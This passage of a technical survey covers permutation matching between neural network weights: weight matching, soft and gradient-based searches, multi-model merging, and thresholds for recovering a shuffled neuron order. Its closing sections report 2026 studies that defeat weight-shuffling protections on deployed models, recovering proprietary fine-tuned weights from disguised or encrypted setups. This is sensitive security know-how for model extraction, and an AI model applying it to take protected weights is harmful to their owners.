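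Ainsworth and colleagues also state that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total within any chosen percentage of the best one. The reduction supports this claim less well, because the constants it adds are much larger than the quadratic assignment score. Even a small percentage error in the total could therefore be larger than the score itself.

The matching problem is hard for the worst possible pairs of weight matrices. Matching a trained network to a shuffled copy of itself is usually much easier, because the incoming weights of the first hidden layer already identify that layer's neurons.

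### Updating one layer at a time

If every permutation except $P_\ell$ stays fixed, only two terms of the objective can change. Moving a matrix from one side of an inner product to the other transposes it, so these terms become

$$\langle W_\ell^A, P_\ell W_\ell^BP_{\ell-1}^\top\rangle_F = \langle P_\ell,\; W_\ell^AP_{\ell-1}(W_\ell^B)^\top\rangle_F$$

$$\langle W_{\ell+1}^A, P_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}^BP_\ell^\top\rangle_F = \langle P_\ell,\; (W_{\ell+1}^A)^\top P_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}^B\rangle_F.$$

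Adding them gives an ordinary table of pair scores:

$$S_\ell = W_\ell^AP_{\ell-1}(W_\ell^B)^\top + (W_{\ell+1}^A)^\top P_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}^B.$$

The first part compares the incoming weights of each neuron of A with those of each neuron of B, after reordering B's weights according to the current matching of the previous layer. The second part does the same for outgoing weights.

The algorithm of Ainsworth and colleagues is a form of coordinate descent, which improves one group of unknowns while holding the others still:

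1. Set every permutation to the identity.
2. Go through the hidden layers in random order. For each one, compute $S_\ell$ from the current neighbouring permutations and replace $P_\ell$ with the solution of the assignment problem.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass changes nothing.

Each update chooses the best $P_\ell$ given the current matchings of the neighbouring layers, so the total never falls. If every change raises the total, the algorithm can never return to an earlier matching, and it must stop because there are finitely many matchings. With exact ties, however, a solver could switch back and forth between two equally good pairings, so an implementation should stop once the total no longer rises.

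Using both incoming and outgoing weights also helps distinguish dead or duplicate neurons, which activation matching can't tell apart. Dead neurons still have weights to compare, unless training has shrunk them to zero, and duplicates may differ in their outgoing weights.

### A two-neuron example

Ainsworth and colleagues illustrate the value of outgoing weights with two tiny networks. Each has one input, two hidden layers of two neurons and one output. There is no activation function, though with positive inputs ReLU would change nothing. Setting the small constant in their example to 0.1 gives

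$$W_1^A = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1.1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2^A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3^A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$$W_1^B = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1.1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2^B = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3^B = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Network A computes $x$ and network B computes $1.1x$. The signal reaches the output through the first neuron of each layer in A and through the second in B, so a good matching swaps B's neurons in both layers. The objective for each of the four possible matchings is as follows.

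| B's layer 1 | B's layer 2 | $W_1$ term | $W_2$ term | $W_3$ term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.31 |
| Kept | Swapped | 2.21 | 0 | 1 | 3.21 |
| Swapped | Swapped | 2.20 | 1 | 1 | 4.20 |
| Swapped | Kept | 2.20 | 0 | 0 | 2.20 |

A simpler method makes one pass from the input and compares only incoming weights. In layer 1, keeping the order scores 2.21 and swapping scores 2.20, so the method keeps the order. In layer 2, keeping scores 0.1 and swapping scores 0, so it keeps the order again, for a total of 2.31. The whole matching therefore depends on the 0.01 difference in layer 1.

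Coordinate descent starts from the same matching. If it visits layer 1 first, it makes no change there. In layer 2, swapping loses 0.1 on the incoming weights but gains 1 on the outgoing ones, which raises the total to 3.21. When it returns to layer 1, swapping loses 0.01 and gains 1, which raises the total to 4.20. Visiting layer 2 first leads to the same two swaps.

After the one-pass matching, the average of the two networks computes about $0.55x$, roughly half of what either original computes. After weight matching, the average computes $1.05x$, halfway between the two originals.

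### How the updates get stuck

Coordinate descent stops when no single layer can improve on its own, but changing two layers together might still raise the total. This can happen even with an exact copy. Take a network with

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1.1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3 = \begin{pmatrix}1&1.1\end{pmatrix}$$

and a copy with the neurons of both hidden layers swapped. The correct matching, which swaps both layers back, has a total of 9.42. The algorithm starts with neither layer swapped, at 8.40. Swapping either layer alone lowers the total to 4.41, so the algorithm stops immediately with every neuron matched wrongly. The one-pass method gets this case right, because the first layer's incoming weights slightly favour the swap.

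If the search instead started with one layer swapped, the result would depend on which layer it updated first. Updating the unswapped layer first would swap that layer too and reach 9.42, while updating the swapped layer first would undo its swap and end at 8.40.

The order of updates matters in larger networks too. Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (*C2M3*, 2024) matched pairs of separately trained ResNet20s, which are small image classifiers, using nine random layer orders for each pair. For one pair, the test accuracy of the average of the matched networks ranged from 60% to 67%, depending only on the order.

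Running the matching in both directions is a quick way to detect a poor solution. The inner product between A and a reordered B equals the one between B and A reordered by the inverse permutation, so if there is a single best matching from B to A, its inverse is the best from A to B. If the two runs disagree by more than a few tied neurons, at least one of them has failed to find the best matching. Crisostomi and colleagues note that weight matching doesn't guarantee agreement. One can also repeat the search with different layer orders and starting permutations and keep the matching with the highest total inner product.

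### What repeated passes achieved in 2022

Ainsworth and colleagues timed weight matching on a single V100, a data-centre GPU that was already several years old. It took 3 seconds for an MLP with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, 33 seconds for ResNet50, and 194 seconds for a ResNet20 with layers 32 times their usual width. In a few tests on shuffled copies, the algorithm found the exact permutation in three or four passes.

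Ainsworth and colleagues also merged two separately trained ResNet50s and tested the result on ImageNet. After weight matching, the merged model was 51.01% accurate, far below the roughly 76% that a single ResNet50 typically reaches. Singh and Jaggi's optimal transport method, which makes one pass and uses only incoming weights, gave 1.38%. Weight matching scored about 7% when limited to a single pass, so most of its advantage over optimal transport on this task came from repeating the updates.

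One pass is too few, probably because the order of the neurons in most neighbouring layers is unknown at the start, so most comparisons line up unrelated weights. In a plain MLP, only the incoming weights of the first hidden layer and the outgoing weights of the last hidden layer are certain to be in the right order. Correct pairs in those layers make the tables for their neighbours more reliable, and later passes carry this information towards the middle.

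On an easier task, the difference in accuracy was small. Singh and Jaggi had published weights for VGG11, another image classifier. Merging these models by weight matching gave 86.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 85.98% for optimal transport. Weight matching took 0.64 seconds and optimal transport took 2.86.

### Keeping the matching soft

One way to avoid bad early choices is to use soft permutations, which delay the final matching. A soft permutation is a table of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column sums to 1. A neuron of A can then be matched 70% to one neuron of B and 30% to another while the search continues.

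#### The Frank–Wolfe method

Crisostomi and colleagues use soft permutations to update all layers at once. At each step, their method computes the same tables $S_\ell$ as weight matching, but for every layer from the current soft permutations. It solves an assignment problem for each table, which gives a set of target permutations $\Pi_\ell$. Then it moves every layer the same fraction $\alpha$ of the way to its target:

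$$P_\ell \leftarrow (1-\alpha)P_\ell + \alpha\,\Pi_\ell.$$

A line search picks the $\alpha$ that raises the total most. The whole procedure is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a general method from 1956 for optimizing under constraints. It doesn't require choosing a layer order, so repeated runs from the same start give the same answer.

Frank–Wolfe's result still depends on where it starts. If it starts at the identity, it gets stuck in the example above where coordinate descent gets stuck at 8.40. If every entry starts at ½, the swap solves both assignment problems, and the first step reaches the correct matching. However, Crisostomi and colleagues compared the identity, an even start and randomized soft starts on three pairs of ResNet20s, and none was consistently best.

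For pairs of models, Frank–Wolfe usually led to merged networks about as good as those from weight matching. For the ResNet20 pair whose accuracy varied between 60% and 67%, it gave 65%, the same as the average over the nine orders. It was also slower, taking 33 seconds for two ResNet20s of ordinary width, while a multi-model version of weight matching took 0.24 seconds. An inspector could run weight matching more than a hundred times in those 33 seconds and keep the best result.

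#### Sinkhorn relaxation

Guerrero Peña, Rapela Medeiros and colleagues (2023), in *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, make the permutations soft enough to train by gradient descent. Each layer has a table $X$ of adjustable numbers, which the Sinkhorn operator turns into a soft permutation:

$$S_\tau(X) = \arg\max_P\; \langle P, X\rangle_F - \tau\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}.$$

The second term favors tables that spread their weight evenly, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly. To compute the result, one takes the exponential of every entry of $X/\tau$, then alternates between dividing each row by its sum and dividing each column by its sum. The experiments used 20 rounds of these divisions and a temperature of 1.

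In the first layer of the two-neuron example, keeping the order scored 2.21 and swapping scored 2.20 when only incoming weights were used. An ordinary assignment solver would choose only to keep the order. The Sinkhorn operator, applied to the same table at a temperature of 1, gives 50.1% to keeping the order and 49.9% to swapping. At a temperature of 0.001, it gives 99.3% to keeping the order.

Because small changes in $X$ now cause small changes in the result, gradient descent can adjust all layers together. Guerrero Peña and colleagues tested this on shuffled copies of networks with only ten neurons per hidden layer. Their method always found the right permutation, while weight matching sometimes stopped with a few neurons misplaced. They acknowledge that their method generally uses more memory than assignment solvers. A layer of 4,096 neurons, for example, needs about 17 million adjustable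 numbers, plus their gradients.

#### Gradual sharpening

Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, avoid gradient descent. Their method goes through the layers from input to output, and at each one it solves the usual assignment problem for $S_\ell$ to get a provisional permutation $\hat P_\ell$. It then reorders the table so that the chosen pairs lie on the diagonal and decomposes it into independent components, each with a strength called a singular value. Raising these values to a power $\tau$ between 0 and 1 makes them more equal. Calling the result $M_\tau$, the update is

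$$P_\ell \leftarrow \hat P_\ell\,\big[\tau M_\tau + (1-\tau)I\big].$$

The method lowers $\tau$ from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, leaving only the permutation $\hat P_\ell$. The intermediate tables pass information about close alternatives to the next layer, though they aren't true soft permutations because their rows and columns need not sum to 1. Ordinary weight matching then refines the result.

Horioka and colleagues tried this on neural radiance fields, networks that store a three-dimensional scene in their weights. For each of eight scenes, they matched two separately trained networks, averaged them, and measured the quality of the rendered images in decibels, where higher is better. Quality was 6.2 without matching, 11.1 after weight matching and 14.4 after their method. Running plain weight matching from input to output gave 10.6, so the order of the layers doesn't explain the improvement.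 The final round of weight matching added 0.2. Activation matching scored highest, at 16.2, but it needs camera positions and rays to feed to both networks.

Some soft searches are slower. Horioka and colleagues also ran OT4P, which replaces permutations with rotations and reflections and optimizes them by gradient descent. On VGG11, whose widest layers have 4,096 neurons, each run took about 40 minutes.

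### Optimizing the merged model's loss

A matching that brings the weights close together isn't necessarily the one that produces the best merged model. The straight-through estimator, the third method of Ainsworth and colleagues, aims for a low loss halfway between the two models:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathcal{L}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Theta_A + \pi(\Theta_B)\big)\right).$$

A permutation can't change by a small amount, so gradient descent can't adjust it directly. The method instead adjusts a set of weights $\tilde\Theta_B$ that can take any values. At each step, it uses weight matching to find the reordering of B closest to $\tilde\Theta_B$, averages this reordered B with A, and computes the loss on a batch of training data. It then applies the resulting gradient to $\tilde\Theta_B$, as if there had been no matching step. Over many steps, $\tilde\Theta_B$ can change enough that a different permutation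 becomes the closest.

If $\tilde\Theta_B$ starts as a copy of A's weights, the first matching is the weight matching of A and B. Ainsworth and colleagues found that this initialization worked better than a random one, even after long optimization, and could not fully explain why. Of their three methods, the straight-through estimator gave the best merged models by a fairly small margin, but it needed by far the most compute.

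The Sinkhorn approach can minimize the same loss, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the objective from that of the search. Guerrero Peña and colleagues compared loss barriers between separately trained MLPs on CIFAR-10:

| What the method optimizes | Assignment-based search | Sinkhorn search |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | 0.27 (weight matching) | 0.19 |
| Loss at the midpoint | 0.15 (straight-through estimator) | 0.05 |

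Both changes helped, but the distance between weights is still the better objective for tracing a copy. With the true permutation, the midpoint between a model and its exact copy is the model itself, so the loss there is the model's own loss. Another permutation could give an equally low loss, whereas the distance between the weights is zero only when the two files match exactly.

The choice of objective also matters for larger groups of models. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) argues that the two objectives rest on different principles, with significant consequences when merging three or more models. One plausible reason is that a low loss between A and B, and another between A and C, need not imply a low loss between B and C. (The paper uses the name "straight-through estimator" for the Sinkhorn version.)

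### Matching several models at once

Separate pairwise matchings of three models can contradict one another, as in the round trip from A through B and C that failed to return A's neurons to their places. C2M3, which stands for cycle-consistent multi-model merging, rules this out. Each model $p$ gets its own permutation $P^p$ for each layer, linking it to a shared ordering called the universe. To map model $q$ onto model $p$, one goes through the universe:

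$$P^{pq} = P^p(P^q)^\top.$$

On a round trip, neighbouring factors cancel:

$$P^A(P^C)^\top\, P^C(P^B)^\top\, P^B(P^A)^\top = I.$$

The method sums the weight matching objectives for all pairs of models and optimizes the permutations with Frank–Wolfe. It merges the models by averaging their weights in the universe ordering, so no model has to serve as the reference.

Crisostomi and colleagues compared C2M3 with Ainsworth and colleagues' MergeMany, which extends weight matching by repeatedly matching one model to the average of the others. Merging five double-width ResNet20s gave a CIFAR-10 test accuracy of 40% with C2M3 and 37% with MergeMany. Applying the REPAIR correction widened the gap, raising accuracy to 69% and 50%.

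Requiring consistent matchings can also lower accuracy. When Crisostomi and colleagues merged three public ResNet50s for ImageNet, accuracy after REPAIR was 7% with C2M3 and 30% with MergeMany. Pairwise tests suggested that two of the three models were hard to match with each other, perhaps because their developers had trained them differently. Since C2M3 requires all the matchings to agree, one difficult pair affects the whole group.

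This guarantee removes a useful check for tracing origins. If three models descend from one ancestor and somebody has shuffled each of them, the true permutations between them agree on every round trip, so agreement between three separate pairwise matchings is some evidence of a common ancestor. C2M3's matchings always agree, even for unrelated models, so their agreement is not evidence of a common ancestor. C2M3 also makes unrelated models look more alike. For five separately trained ResNet20s, matching raised the cosine similarity between their weights from about 0.12 to about 0.32.

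In another experiment, Crisostomi and colleagues trained ten copies of one network, all starting from the same weights, on separate data. C2M3 quickly returned the identity permutation for all of them, as expected if training leaves the order of neurons largely intact. But the search also started at the identity, so the result may only reflect the starting point. Here too, shuffling one model's neurons before matching makes the test fair.

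### Where plain weight matching is still in use

Many researchers still use the 2022 algorithm or a close variant, especially to align large collections of networks. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) trains a generator to produce the weights of new networks. If the training examples had arbitrary neuron orders, the generator would have to learn many versions of the same network. *DeepWeightFlow* therefore first uses weight matching to align every example with one reference network. Weight matching needs only the weight files, is fast enough to run on every example, and leaves each network's function unchanged.

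The generator in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) treats reordered versions of a network the same way by design, so the examples don't need to be aligned beforehand.

Weight matching has no local optima for networks with one hidden layer. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) uses such networks to study how data change over time. The paper represents each hidden neuron as a single list of its incoming and outgoing weights. It matches the neurons of every network to a set of average neurons, recomputes the averages, and repeats both steps. Each matching is exact, but the averages depend on where the process starts.

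Much like PLeaS, *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks* (2026) merges only the most similar neurons of two models instead of matching every neuron. For complete matchings, Crisostomi suggests methods based on the quadratic assignment problem for future research.

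## Recovering a secret permutation from a copied model

Unscrambling an exact copy is easier than the general matching problem, because the inspector can look for equal rows instead of similar ones. In an altered copy, each neuron has to resemble its true partner more than thousands of others.

### Exact copies

In the first hidden layer, the inputs come in the same order in both models, so shuffling the neurons reorders the rows of the weight matrix without changing their entries. The inspector can therefore sort the rows of both matrices in dictionary order and pair the two sorted lists, without a score table or an assignment solver. Ainsworth and colleagues introduce weight matching with the same observation that, leaving biases aside, neurons with equal rows compute the same feature.

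The columns of the second layer follow the order of the first layer's neurons, which the inspector now knows. Once the inspector puts these columns back in order, the second layer's rows also equal rows in the original model, so the inspector can match them and repeat the process for each layer up to the output.

Duplicate neurons are the only complication. The inspector can leave them unmatched until the next layer is in order and then compare their outgoing weights.

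Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are simpler still. Each block contains an MLP that reads from the residual stream, a vector that every block reads from and adds to. Unless someone has reordered the stream's channels, which is a separate problem, every MLP's inputs are in a known order. The inspector can therefore match each MLP on its own, as if it were a first hidden layer.

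Even when the column order is unknown, the inspector can match the rows of an exact copy to those of the original by comparing their sorted entries. This works only for exact copies. Two unrelated rows of 4,096 normally distributed weights have sorted lists with a cosine similarity above 0.999, so even a little noise can cause wrong matches.

Weight matching also recovered shuffled copies exactly in the tests mentioned earlier, but Ainsworth and colleagues describe those tests so briefly that we can tell little about how often the search fails. Comparing rows for equality is faster and more reliable than weight matching.

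### How much noise a match can survive

Suppose fine-tuning adds a change to a neuron's row of incoming weights, and the change is $r$ times as long as the row. In thousands of dimensions, a random change is nearly perpendicular to the row, so the cosine similarity between the old row and the new one is about

$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

A change one tenth as long as the row leaves a cosine of 0.995. A change as long as the row leaves 0.71, and one ten times as long still leaves 0.10.

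Whether 0.10 is enough depends on the best score among the wrong partners. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. A normal variable exceeds $t$ standard deviations with a probability of roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$. Among $n$ wrong partners, the largest score is therefore near the point where $n e^{-t^2/2} = 1$, which gives $t = \sqrt{2\ln n}$. Among all $n^2$ pairs in the table, $t = \sqrt{4\ln n}$. The largest wrong cosines are then about

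$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}} \text{ for one neuron} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{4\ln n}{d}} \text{ over all pairs.}$$

In Llama 2-7B, each MLP has $n = 11{,}008$ neurons that read from $d = 4{,}096$ channels, so the two values are 0.067 and 0.095. If its rows were random, matching could still work after a change almost ten times as long as the rows.

This estimate treats the true score as fixed, but the true score also fluctuates. For any two neurons, the right pairing scores $2c$ higher on average than the pairing that swaps their partners. This difference combines four scores, so its standard deviation is about $2/\sqrt{d}$. There are about $n^2/2$ possible swaps, and the largest fluctuation among them is about $2\sqrt{4\ln n/d}$. The right pairing therefore scores higher than every swap if $c$ is above $\sqrt{4\ln n/d}$, which is again 0.095.

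Theorems on a related problem confirm this value. Dai, Cullina and Kiyavash (2019), in *Database Alignment with Gaussian Features*, studied two databases that describe the same people without naming them. Each person has a list of normally distributed features in both databases, and the two lists are correlated. Replacing people with neurons and features with weights gives the matching problem. They proved that the most likely matching is correct, with a probability approaching 1 as $n$ grows, if the mutual information between a person's two lists is somewhat above $2\ln n$. Mutual information measures how much one list reveals about the other. When every feature has the same correlation $\rho$, it equals

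$$I = -\frac{d}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2) \approx \frac{d\rho^2}{2}.$$

Setting this equal to $2\ln n$ gives $\rho = \sqrt{4\ln n/d}$. They also proved a converse for equally correlated features: if the information is a fixed percentage below $2\ln n$, every algorithm's chance of finding the whole matching goes to zero.

*Gaussian Database Alignment and Gaussian Planted Matching* (Dai, Cullina and Kiyavash, 2023) compares three ways of using the same scores: solving the assignment problem, choosing the best partner for each neuron separately, and accepting every pair whose score exceeds a cutoff. The table below gives the paper's thresholds, converted to cosines, for a layer of 11,008 random rows in 4,096 dimensions.

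| Method | Nearly all neurons correct | Every neuron correct |
|---|---|---|
| Linear assignment | 0.067 | 0.095 |
| Best partner for each neuron | 0.067 | 0.135 |
| Cutoff on each pair | 0.067 | 0.163 |

The one-to-one rule does not change the point at which most matches become correct. It helps with the last few errors, because a neuron whose score with its true partner is low by chance can still be matched correctly once the other neurons are matched to their own partners.

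Between the two thresholds for linear assignment, the number of errors falls gradually as the cosine rises. The bounds of Dai and colleagues give around $n^{3/4}$ errors at a cosine of 0.092, or about a tenth of the layer, and around $\sqrt{n}$ just below 0.095, or 105 neurons. These bounds hold in the limit of large $n$ and leave out smaller factors, so they give only the order of magnitude.

Kunisky and Niles-Weed (2021), in *Strong recovery of geometric planted matchings*, reached the same limit by a different route. They took $n$ random points, moved each one by random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and shuffled the results, as in tracking identical particles from one photograph to the next. When $d$ is much larger than $\ln n$, linear assignment makes no errors if the noise variance is below

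$$\frac{d}{4\ln n}.$$

For the Llama layer this is 110 times the variance of the weights, so the noise can be about 10.5 times as long as the row. They conjectured that slightly more noise would cause errors in a fixed share of the matches. The later theorem of Dai and colleagues implies that accuracy declines more gradually in high dimensions, with the number of errors rising from zero to about $\sqrt{n}$.

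Layers with few inputs tolerate far less noise, because some neurons' weight rows are bound to lie close together. Kunisky and Niles-Weed found that in low dimensions, perfect recovery of $n$ neurons with $d$ inputs each requires a noise variance well below $n^{-4/d}$. For 256 neurons with three inputs each, the noise must be well below 2.5% of the size of the weights.

### Why real weights need a larger margin

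The rows of a trained layer do not point in random directions. Training makes some directions in the input much more important than others, and many neurons use the same ones. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the rows along the $k$-th of $d$ perpendicular directions, chosen so that the rows vary independently along them. The cosine between two unrelated rows then has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, with

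$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

If all directions matter equally, this effective dimension equals $d$. If 400 directions share nearly all the variance, it is about 400. The largest cosines for wrong matches in the Llama example then rise from 0.067 and 0.095 to 0.22 and 0.31.

Similar neurons also need a larger margin. If two neurons of the reference model have a cosine similarity of $g$, the matching can distinguish them only by the difference between their rows, whose length is proportional to $\sqrt{1-g}$. The amount of random noise the matching can tolerate shrinks by the same factor. At $g = 0.99$, it can tolerate a tenth as much noise as for an unrelated pair. In the Llama example, this smaller amount is a change about as long as the row itself.

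Fine-tuning isn't random noise either. It can push many neurons in the same direction, or push two similar neurons towards each other. A guarantee that covers every possible change has to be much stricter. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, prove one for a matching that minimizes the distance between the weights. Let $W$ be the reference matrix, $\tau$ the change made by fine-tuning, and $\delta$ the smallest distance between $W$ and any reordering of its rows:

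$$\delta = \min_{S \neq I}\lVert SW - W\rVert_F.$$

The copy's distance from the reference is $\lVert\tau\rVert_F$ under the right permutation and at least $\delta - \lVert\tau\rVert_F$ under any other. The right permutation therefore gives the smallest distance whenever $\lVert\tau\rVert_F$ is less than $\delta/2$.

The reordering closest to $W$ swaps its two most similar rows, so $\delta$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance between them. For 11,008 random rows of equal length in 4,096 dimensions, the condition allows a total change of about 0.9% of the matrix's size. If the change were random noise, it could be a thousand times larger and the permutation could still be recovered. The theorem's limit is much stricter because it has to cover the case where the entire change falls on the two most similar rows.

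Guo and colleagues found that changes from fine-tuning were typically 0.1% to 1% of the size of the pre-trained weights, and concluded that the condition holds overwhelmingly in practice. That seems too confident, since a single pair of duplicate neurons makes $\delta$ zero and removes the guarantee for the whole layer. Recovery usually succeeds anyway, mostly because the changes are spread over all the rows.

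A condition on each neuron separately is more useful. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron's margin as its score with its true partner minus its highest score with any wrong partner. If noise changes each of a neuron's scores by at most $\varepsilon$, and the margin is more than $2\varepsilon$, the true partner still has the highest score. When this holds for every neuron, the true permutation contains the highest entry of every row in the table, so no other matching can have a higher total. If it fails for a few neurons, the rest may still be matched correctly.

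### When rows and columns are both shuffled

In all these results, the inspector knows the order of the columns. *Settling the Sharp Reconstruction Thresholds of Random Graph Matching* (Wu, Xu and Yu, 2021) studies a harder problem, in which one secret permutation reorders both the rows and the columns of a symmetric $n \times n$ table. For example, the table might record how often each pair of people in a group write to one another, with the names removed. A second table contains correlated values with the people in a different order, and the task is to match each person across the two tables.

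For normally distributed entries with correlation $\rho$, the threshold is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{4\ln n}{n}.$$

The most likely permutation is exactly right with a probability approaching 1 above the threshold, while no method can recover even a small fixed share of the permutation below it. When the order of the columns is known, accuracy instead declines gradually. The difference probably arises because the same permutation orders the rows and the columns, so errors in matching some rows make other rows harder to match.

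For $n = 4{,}096$, the threshold is a correlation of 0.090. A square matrix with known columns has the same threshold for perfect recovery, so in principle hiding the columns hardly protects the permutation. The difficulty is computational, because finding the most likely permutation now requires solving a quadratic assignment problem.

Ding and Li (2022), in *A polynomial time iterative algorithm for matching Gaussian matrices with non-vanishing correlation*, found the first algorithm for this kind of problem that runs in time polynomial in $n$ at any fixed correlation, however small. The exponent of $n$ in its running time increases as the correlation weakens. The algorithm needs the correlation to stay fixed as $n$ grows, while the information threshold falls towards zero.

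The algorithm needs some correct pairs to find the others. None are given, so it tries every possible choice of partners for a fixed number of rows. With the constants in the proof, that means more than $10^{20}$ rows, so nobody could run the algorithm on a real layer. If the starting pairs were given, the running time would grow only slightly faster than $n^2$.

Hidden layers in an MLP are a slightly different problem, because the rows and columns of a matrix between two hidden layers have separate permutations. But the network's inputs and outputs are known pairs, and they help there too.

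### Recovery rates on real models in 2026

Three studies from 2026 tested recovery on real transformers whose protection relied on shuffling. The studies differ in what was secret and in what an attacker could compare it with.

#### Disguised weights on a customer's device

Some companies want to run a private model on hardware that a customer controls. One design keeps the secrets in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor, and gives the graphics processor only disguised weights. Liu and colleagues studied a disguise called ArrowCloak, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025. It rescales each weight vector, adds a different multiple of one shared vector to each, and then shuffles them. Liu and colleagues used the exact public model from which the private one had been fine-tuned as their reference.

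Liu and colleagues recovered every position in BERT and GPT-2, two language models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and in two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. They recovered 99.95% and 99.92% of the positions in two vision transformers. The three reconstructed classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs.

These rates count weight vectors in every protected matrix, including those in attention layers, so they do not measure the recovery of hidden neurons alone. The conditions also made recovery easier, because the disguise shuffled each matrix's outputs but left its inputs in their original order.

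The few errors in the vision transformers seem to be large. For each vector, the study ranked all candidates by score and recorded the rank of the true match, which averaged 1.27 in the first model and 1.31 in the second. If the true match ranked first for every correctly matched vector, it ranked around 540th and 390th on average for the mismatched ones, which is close to chance in layers of 768 to 3,072 vectors. Some vectors may have been nearly zero, or otherwise useless for matching. The type of fine-tuning seems a less likely cause, since recovery was also 99.91% in a version of the first model where random noise replaced the changes from fine-tuning.

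In a second experiment, recovery depended heavily on the reference model. It was 100% with the model from which the private GPT-2 was derived, but 0.09%, little better than guessing, with an independently trained GPT-2 of the same shape. The right reference could also be distinguished by the average gap between a vector's best and second-best cosine, which was 0.80 with the right reference and 0.01 with the wrong one.

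Recovering the order is also easier than recovering the weights. Liu and colleagues strengthened the disguise by replacing the single shared vector with up to 512 vectors in a 768-dimensional space. With 512, they still matched 99.98% of the vectors in BERT, but the reconstructed model agreed with the original on only 48% of inputs, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary disguise. Matching a vector takes only enough information to distinguish it from a few thousand others, while rebuilding a working model takes nearly all the information in the weights.

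#### Models protected against merging

Guo and colleagues examined defences for people who publish a fine-tuned model but don't want others to merge it with related models. One defence, called Params, shuffles the MLP neurons and rescales the attention weights. The model works as before, but averaging its weights with those of related models produces nonsense. The reference for recovering the permutation was again the public pre-trained model.

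The study measured the performance of merged models on the protected model's task.

| Model | Unprotected | Protected | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, average of eight image tasks | 67.2 | 5.5 | 66.4 |
| GPT-2, average of seven language tasks | 68.8 | 51.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, average of three language tasks | 49.1 | 3.1 | 48.9 |

Recovery brought performance back to within 1.6 points of the unprotected level in all three cases. Because it also had to repair the attention weights, most neurons must have returned to the right places. But these figures don't measure the fraction of neurons matched correctly, since swapping two similar neurons would barely affect the merged model's performance.

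A variant called Params-D also deletes some weights at random. After recovery, the merged models scored 65.0 on the image tasks and 47.8 on the Qwen2-7B tasks, 1.4 and 1.1 points lower than without the deletions. Some of that loss may come from the missing weights rather than from wrong matches.

#### Shuffled activations in encrypted computation

In secure inference, a customer and a company run a model together without the customer revealing their input or the company revealing its weights. Because encrypted computation is slow for nonlinear steps such as activation functions, some systems show the customer the intermediate activations, in a new random order each time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, tested whether this shuffling hides the model. They had no reference weights, so they could only compare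 a shuffled list of activations with another shuffled list from the same layer, whose values differed by small rounding errors.

Li, Wang and colleagues matched an average of 2,046 of the 2,048 neurons in a layer of Pythia-70m, a small language model, when the system computed with 18 binary digits after the point. They matched 2,040 with 16 digits and 1,996 with 14. In GPT-2, they matched between 3,052 and 3,070 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer. They report mismatches below 2% at every precision, but matching 1,996 of 2,048 neurons is an error rate of 2.5%.

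Each neuron is identified by a single number, so $d = 1$. For low dimensions, Kunisky and Niles-Weed's theorem predicts that the number of matching errors grows in proportion to the noise. Removing two binary digits makes the rounding errors four times as large, so it should also quadruple the number of matching errors. In the Pythia layer, that number rose from 2 to 8 to 52, roughly as predicted, although real activations are not normally distributed.

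The matching in this study puts many lists into one common order, which may differ from the order in the company's own file. That was enough to reconstruct the weights approximately, up to a reordering. The reconstruction was less successful than the matching. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 44 for the reconstructed Pythia and 32 for the original. A few minutes of further training lowered the reconstructed model's perplexity to 32.4.

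### What lowers recovery

#### Rescaled neurons

Rescaling a copy's ReLU neurons can cause a matching based on raw inner products to pair the wrong neurons. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights (1, 0) and (2, 1). Comparing them with an unaltered copy gives a total of 1 + 5 = 6 for the correct pairing and 2 + 2 = 4 for the crossed one. If the incoming weights of the copy's first neuron are multiplied by 10, the totals become 10 + 5 = 15 and 20 + 2 = 22, so the matching selects the crossed pairing.

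Dividing every row by its length before matching removes the effect of scaling. The correct pairing then scores 2 and the crossed one 1.79. Each bias term must also be divided by the length of its row.

In an MLP with several hidden layers, normalizing the rows of each matrix only partly undoes the rescaling. Rescaling a neuron also divides its outgoing weights, which form a column of the next matrix, so it distorts every row of that matrix. Once the inspector has matched a layer, the ratio of row lengths in each matched pair gives the neuron's scaling factor, and multiplying the column by that factor restores the column. In a fine-tuned copy, this estimate is slightly off because training also changes the row lengths.

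#### Duplicate and dead neurons

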